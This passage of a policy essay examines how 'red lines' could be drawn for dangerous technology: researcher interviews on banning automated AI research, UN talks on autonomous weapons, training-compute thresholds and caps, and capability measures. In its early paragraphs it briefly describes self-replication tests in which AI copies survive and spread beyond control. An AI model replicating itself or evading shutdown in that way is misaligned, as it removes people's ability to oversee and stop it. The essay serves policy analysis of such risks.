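AI researchers disagree about bans of this kind. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of their own work, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, and even supporters saw difficulties in applying them.

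The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, when crossed, should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. This is looser than a ban because an emergency investigation could count as a big response. A researcher could therefore have supported a red line in the interview and still opposed a law like Sanders and Casar's.

Field and colleagues call one difficulty the specification problem. The red line "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well, but nobody knows how to measure it, while a limit on a particular test score is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about.

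For example, a professor in the same interviews suggested watching for a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Anyone could check that, but as a legal limit it would catch a reliable coding tool that produced no new ideas about AI, and miss a system that came up with a better way to train models but relied on people or other software for the coding. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI, so a limit based on coding might measure the wrong part of AI research.

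The self-replication experiments have the same problem. "The copy runs and answers requests" is a clear test, and models that fit on a personal computer passed it in 2025 without causing an emergency. People fear copies that spread and cannot be stopped, and *RepliBench* tried to get closer to that danger by adding tasks that involve money, identity checks and survival. Its test is more realistic but much harder to write into a law, because someone has to decide how many of the 20 families of tasks a system may pass.

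The interviewees also worried about timing. One said that red lines drawn too early could prevent useful work, while those drawn too late would be useless when needed. Another thought that if AI automated some research, it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", and a ban would have sacrificed progress for nothing. A former employee of a leading company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is partly a compliment, because a company cannot negotiate an exception to a fixed rule. A rule that depends on the words "could lead to" is less fixed, because companies can argue about what the words cover.

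Almost all the interviewees favoured greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested that companies report how far they have automated their research and give outsiders more information about the models they use internally. Such duties could begin at a fairly low level of automation, because a mistake there would create some paperwork rather than halt research. But a report only helps if a government has the power and time to act on it. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt.

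The sample is small and not random. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place about a year before the bills, and opinion inside the companies may have shifted since. By the time of the monitoring bill, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development, but it doesn't propose a particular limit.

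## Bans on autonomous weapons

Navies have used guns that can choose their own targets since about 1980, so diplomats who want to restrict autonomous weapons have plenty of examples on which to test their definition, whereas lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have no agreed example. Hardly anyone wants to ban all autonomous weapons, so the diplomats' definition has to cover the objectionable ones and exclude the accepted ones.

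States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### The working definition

A Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) does most of the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person described its targets in advance, or if an army uses it only to destroy equipment.

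The group settled its final wording on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's account of the official documents, reports that a weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the timing and either the specific target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. Telling the weapon to look for tanks would not be enough, because it would then determine which tanks to hit.

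A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, without an operator intervening. But it is doubtful whether a mine "identifies" or "selects" that person. A pressure plate can't distinguish a soldier from a child, although its designers arguably described the target as anything above a certain weight. The December draft left room to exclude some types of weapon later, and mines are an obvious candidate because the CCW already has a protocol on them.

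The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, clearly meets the definition. In automatic mode, its radar finds an incoming object, its computer determines from the object's speed and course whether it is a threat, and the gun fires. Few governments object, since the gun is usually used at sea against uncrewed targets. Its defensive purpose doesn't exclude it from the definition. In den Bosch said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

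A loitering munition flies over an area until it has a target, then crashes into the target. Only some are autonomous. The operator of an American Switchblade watches a video feed and picks the target, whereas Israel's Harpy can search for radar signals and dive at the source by itself. The Harpy meets the definition of an autonomous weapon even though its operators choose the search area and the type of target.

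Radio jamming in Ukraine has encouraged the use of drones that guide themselves only in the last seconds. A pilot steers the drone by video and locks on to a vehicle, then software flies the remaining distance in case the radio link fails. Because the pilot has chosen the target and when to attack, the drone falls outside the definition. But if the software loses the vehicle behind some trees and locks on to a different one, it has selected a target by itself.

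### Autonomy by degrees

Suppose that a pilot could give the same drone any of these instructions:

- hit this truck
- hit any truck in this column of six
- hit any truck on this road in the next ten minutes
- hit any military vehicle in this district today

The agreed wording seems to draw the line between the second and third instructions, because the pilot has identified the column but "any truck on this road" is a category. But if the column is the only traffic on the road, the third instruction is hardly more dangerous than the second and much safer than the fourth. It is also unclear how to classify the drone itself. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that a drone able to follow the last instruction is always autonomous, while the exception suggests that this depends on which instruction the pilot gives.

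The phrase "meaningful human control" focuses attention on the person rather than the machine. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. If a drone kills a family by mistake, a court needs to find somebody who understood what the weapon might do and could have prevented the deaths.

The December draft instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures to achieve it. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it must have a way to be switched off in time or to disable itself. These rules add to the definition, because an army could break them with a weapon formally under an officer's command.

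However, neither phrase specifies how long a person must have to decide, how much they must know, or how many weapons they may supervise at once. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a hostile missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. They made the final decision themselves, but it was not a very meaningful one because they had about a minute to make it.

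Governments also disagree about when humans must exercise control. Türkiye has stated that a weapon need not be under constant, direct control at every phase of its use. On a loose reading of this position, an officer who approved a search area in the morning would still be in control of a strike that evening.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Supporters of new rules mostly favour a two-tier approach, in which governments prohibit the worst autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armies could use other autonomous weapons subject to conditions such as testing, training and human control.

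This version's prohibitions largely repeat international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not. Repeating those rules may help armies see how they apply to unpredictable software, but would make few additional weapons illegal.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target for a while but could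 be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the agreed definition? | Would the ICRC's additions allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Doubtful | No, if it counts as autonomous |
| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition that finds military radars | Yes | Yes |
| Drone whose pilot has locked on to one truck | No | The additions would not apply |
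| Drone that searches a trench for soldiers | Yes | No |

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is easier to apply than most of the definitions in the Geneva drafts. It is closer to Schelling's "no gas" than to "some gas", because it does not depend on how well a machine recognises people. It is harder to apply to occupied vehicles. A weapon that searches for tanks has a vehicle as its target profile, even though the tank has a crew. Motorcycles are harder still, because a weapon that recognises a moving motorcycle has in effect recognised its rider.

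The text that the experts adopted in September leaves out the ICRC's two additions and an earlier paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the previous day's meeting, In den Bosch explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but accepted the text.

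日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC later criticised the result for only confirming general principles. According to the ICRC, a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support, but the final version omitted it.

### What each side wants

The ICRC's best reason for its proposed ban is the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking that law. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

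Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty. Its argument about responsibility would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because somebody should still answer for the remaining mistakes.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the CCW. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. The disagreement over what counts as human control supports this concern. Austria also said that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues, which is plausible after a decade of talks.

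The United States prefers a non-binding document. According to 日本時事新聞, it argues that governments could revise such a document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about civilians is the strongest, since a missile that could recognise a school bus and turn away would be better than one that could not. But it works better against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against a ban on those that target people, and the two-tier proposal would leave most of the others legal.

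Russia argues that existing law applies in full and sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It agrees that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Russia is right that existing law applies, since a commander who launches a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers is already breaking it. But the law is less helpful when governments disagree about what it requires of the commander, and letting each state decide would preserve that disagreement.

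China supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say at the preparatory meeting whether the rules should be binding. India worries about stigmatising new technology and wanted enough time for further deliberation.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, and a year later over 70 had done so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Unlike the General Assembly, the CCW's Review Conference could not decide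 by majority.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. It instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. According to 日本時事新聞, which follows the adopted document, the instrument should specify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. The experts must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. They will report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

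| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

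The conference therefore refused a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but it did not accept the American demand for a non-binding text either. The decision goes slightly further than the previous mandate, from 2023, which only allowed the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument". The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed in September. The experts will next meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

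The adopted document doesn't name the states that objected. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) reports for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a legally binding instrument, so some may not have been firmly committed to one.

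Russia seems to have done the most to weaken the final wording. Its objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Farge. Løvold (2026) gives a detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, but writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

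The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the same but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The less hopeful view is easier to defend because, although removing "negotiate" didn't stop the experts from drafting rules, Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

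Some observers and former officers want to prepare for talks outside the CCW, where a majority could agree on a treaty without the objectors. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the main producers may ignore it. They might accept a weaker text negotiated within the CCW. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against moving the talks because it feared this would divide states further.

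### Limits on time, area and numbers

A treaty could avoid some of the trouble over the word "autonomous" by limiting what a weapon does after launch. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make autonomously. It gives no figures, and its only standard is that the limits should let the people responsible "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, so setting them remains a matter of judgement.

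Numerical limits on time and area would be clearer than the category of autonomous weapons. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a mine identifies its victim, but they would agree that a mine left in the ground for a month had exceeded a one-hour limit. The CCW's 1996 rules already use such figures, requiring at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days.

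Choosing a figure for drones is harder. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip half a kilometre wide can search 50 square kilometres in an hour, which might be harmless over open sea but disastrous over a city. A ship may need its missile defence switched on for days. A single time limit would therefore rule out the ship's fairly safe missile defence while allowing the drone to search a city.

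Limits on each weapon also do not cap what many weapons can do together. Twenty of these drones could search 1,000 square kilometres in the same hour if their paths did not overlap, and could make twenty attacks even if each was allowed only one. The draft partly addresses this by referring to the scale of the whole operation, but a commander could still divide one operation into several unless the treaty also defined "operation".

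A cap on how many autonomous weapons a country may deploy would be even harder to define than a ban. It would need the same definition of an autonomous weapon to determine which weapons to count. The count could also change overnight, because a software update might let thousands of remotely piloted drones choose their own targets.

The type of target is a category, although the draft lists it with duration and area, which are quantities. A rule limiting weapons to targets that are military by nature clearly allows attacks on tanks, but it is less clear whether it allows them on a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun. Even so, it may protect civilians better than a time limit, since a weapon that attacks only warships is unlikely to hit a civilian vehicle however long it searches. Negotiators could combine the two kinds of limit by allowing ship defences to run for days and drones over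 towns for only a few minutes, but they would then have to define "ship defence" and "town".

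## Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have already set numerical thresholds for training compute, whereas diplomats have yet to agree how long a drone may search or how many attacks it may make. Most of the legal thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and all of them trigger requirements rather than cap compute. Only treaty proposals contain caps, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### How to estimate training compute

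A developer can estimate the compute for an ordinary training run from two numbers, the model's parameters and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

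6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size, at 3.8 × 10^25.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token, because the computer does no arithmetic with the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The smaller count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger count would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

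The formula also leaves out much of the compute used outside the main run. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and generating it takes about two operations per parameter per token. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the grades it receives, and both the attempts and the learning take compute. Developers also use compute on some runs that they later discard, either because the runs failed or because they were only experiments.

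The rules differ on which computation counts beyond the main training run. The AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, while California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues includes large searches for good training settings, even though developers discard most of the resulting models. Because chips work faster with less precise numbers, the draft would count either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so that developers couldn't reduce the count by using a less precise format.

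Outsiders often can't use the formula because companies keep the inputs secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI used the method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train. With an average error, the true figure could be 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

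### The figures in law

| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | Form | What crossing it starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Trigger | Evaluating and reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | In force; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 | Trigger | Publishing information about new models, reporting serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
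| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Trigger | Publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 (lower for biological models) | Trigger | Reporting training runs and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate | More than 10^26 | Trigger | Government testing before deployment | Bill, introduced in September 2025 |

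The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to capping training compute. It would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. But a company that took part could still train a model with a hundred times that much compute, so the threshold is not an upper limit.

Both state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They therefore combine a compute threshold with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, and a university that carried out a very large training run would avoid those duties.

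The EU threshold carries the largest penalties. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers face these penalties for neglecting their duties, not for the size of their models.

### The caps in treaty proposals

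Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found compute limits in four. These are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

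| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Hardware speed forbidden above (FLOP/s) | Hardware licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

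Even this table required some interpretation. Al Ramiah and colleagues call 10^25 an "initial ceiling", but they add that crossing such figures would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds like a trigger rather than a cap. Their stated aim is to stop training runs above the threshold, though, so Koopmanschap and Barten seem right to treat it as a cap.

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because they are meant to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress roughly where it stood in 2025. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they chose a figure a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, to leave some room for better algorithms. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download and nobody could recall them, so the draft would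 let people keep using them but cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

A limit below current levels is not unusual in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

Miotti and Aguirre would allow much larger models, but developers would need a regulator's licence to train one using between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Their cap of 10^27 therefore only has to stop models they consider too dangerous to license. The largest model on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, is xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, less than half of that limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no detailed argument for 10^25, but they count earlier use by the EU and the United States as an advantage of compute thresholds.

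The date of a proposal matters too. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed a threshold of 10^21 in 2023. That is a ten-thousandth of the level at which *A Narrow Path* would start licensing. By Belfield's figures, it is also half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

A limit on hardware speed determines how quickly someone could exceed the limit on total compute. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about four months. At 10^19 FLOP/s it takes just over three years, which gives inspectors much longer to notice. A speed limit also restricts how fast a company can run a finished model, which a cap on training compute does not. But data centres with more than 100,000 such chips already exist, so a limit at either speed would affect existing facilities.

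### Why compute has tracked ability

The case for all these figures depends on scaling laws, which are patterns, found by experiment, in how models improve as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page. GPT-4, released four years later, passed a simulated bar exam, and Belfield estimates that it took 10,000 times as much compute to train.

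In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered what else a regulator might measure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the pair thought a model's design was hard to quantify and knew of no standard measure of training data quality. The number of parameters is easy to state, but they judged compute easier to monitor.

Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores is evidence that compute and ability are linked. The method would fail badly if they were unrelated, and its average error of 2.2 is small when training runs differ by many powers of ten. But it worked only because Epoch AI compared models that used compute about equally efficiently. Epoch AI also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they gain ability from compute used after training.

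### Why the link is weakening

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the slow end of the range, in which a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. How fast this requirement falls determines how soon a developer could legally train a model that a treaty's cap was meant to prevent.

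| Compute the model needs today | Cap | Time until it fits under the cap at 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 years | 13 months |

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have little data on how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress by how much less compute a given ability takes and by how much more ability a given amount of compute produces. It covered too few models to determine whether progress is faster for large models than for small ones, so a rate based on mid-sized models may be wrong for the models a treaty would limit.

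Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the slow rate.

A cap on training compute would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms, but probably not enough to hold AI capability steady. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the techniques in leading open models, and found that about half of the techniques could have come from teams with no more than eight H100 chips.

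Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. Suppose the model in the worked example, which has 400 billion parameters, generates a trillion tokens of answers, and a developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.13% of the compute used to train the large model. Generating the answers takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if a rule counted both, the total would be below the strictest cap in the table. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but stronger than expected from its own training compute.

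A rule could also count the compute used to train any large model whose output a new model is trained on. But a lot of text on the internet now comes from large models, so almost every new model's total would include some of their compute, and regulators would have to decide how much.

Inference compute also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with inference compute. The figures are illustrative, but such a reduction would bring a model from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one. Ansari also points out that neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order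 attaches any duty to inference compute.

Barnett, who also worked on the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring under a treaty. This is plausible for a single model that reasons for weeks on a very hard problem. The argument is weaker for copies spread over many small clusters, because Barnett also notes that a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

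These objections are stronger against caps than against triggers. If a trigger is used as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler favour, a harmless model that it catches undergoes some unnecessary testing before a regulator lets it through. A cap has no second stage, so unless it allows exceptions, it can permanently block a useful model. Neither a trigger nor a cap catches dangerous models that need little compute.

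### How many models will cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and that 81 will exceed 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). The forecast assumes that the compute available for AI will grow about fourfold each year, that developers will spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and that they will divide this training compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

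Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that are probably below it but that Epoch AI could not rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, which is too early to test a forecast for 2028. Reaching the forecast total of 165 would take about 38 new models a year. The first 33 came out at less than half that rate, but Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more than the last. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's figure within months, which would fit or even exceed Kumar and Manning's forecast.

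In April 2025, Kumar and Manning knew of two models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80, so California's regulators can't plan their staffing very precisely.

The number of models a regulator would supervise could also differ from these figures. It could be lower because some of the models are available only in China, or higher because Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, as one model, while a law might count them as two. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models and probably miss some obscure ones.

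### Which way to move the number

If a training compute threshold never changes, it covers more and more models when used as a regulatory trigger, and allows increasingly capable models when used as a cap. People therefore agree that thresholds need updating, but disagree on whether to raise or lower them.

France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold so that fewer local companies would face the duties it triggers, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

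Raising the AI Act's compute threshold over time keeps its duties on the most advanced models. But if 10^25 FLOP was enough for a dangerous ability when lawmakers chose the figure in 2023, developers can now reach the same ability with less, which is a reason to lower it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art" (text as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), but leaves open whether to raise or lower it. One of the Act's two examples of a relevant change, better algorithms, is a reason to lower the figure. The other, more efficient hardware, is a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs cheaper and more common.

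The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. It would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, so if the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. They expect this to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That would suit a regulator with a limited staff who is mainly worried about the newest models, but not one worried about help with making weapons, because that help remains dangerous even when it comes from a cheap model. The threshold also could not work as a cap, since each record-breaking run would raise the limit for the next.

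Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise their cap using broad tests of ability. The panel could lower the cap when a model matched an earlier one's scores with less compute. They reject tests as the main limit because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, but they consider tests good enough for adjusting the cap if the panel leaves a large safety margin.

The panel would have to meet often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler suggested reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months. In two months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a sixth at the slow rate of algorithmic progress and by half at the fast rate. At the fast rate, a yearly meeting would come far too late.

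A cap also can't keep falling forever. To hold capability constant, the cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 after about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate. Even a small cluster could then exceed the cap, and small clusters are hard for inspectors to find. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

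For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers to check that nobody was working on forbidden ones. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restriction of this kind, but warns that it would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

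Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions also bring back the disputes over definitions that their cap was supposed to prevent, because somebody would have to decide which research "advances toward artificial superintelligence" and which only makes a safe product cheaper to run.

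## Limits on measured capability

Compute only approximates what a model can do, so a law might cap capability directly. It could forbid any model that scores above a set mark on a test, or that can complete tasks beyond a set length. None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed caps capability, but researchers measure it in several ways that lawmakers could use.

### Four measures and their units

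| Measure | Unit | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a single test (a benchmark) | Per cent | 100% or 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Time horizon | Human working time | About 12 hours at 50% success (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Composite index | Points on a scale that combines many tests | Above 150, the score fixed for GPT-5, a model from 2025 |
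| Speed-up of AI research | Multiple of an earlier rate | About 2 for progress in ability, 8 for code written (both at Anthropic, 2026) |

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

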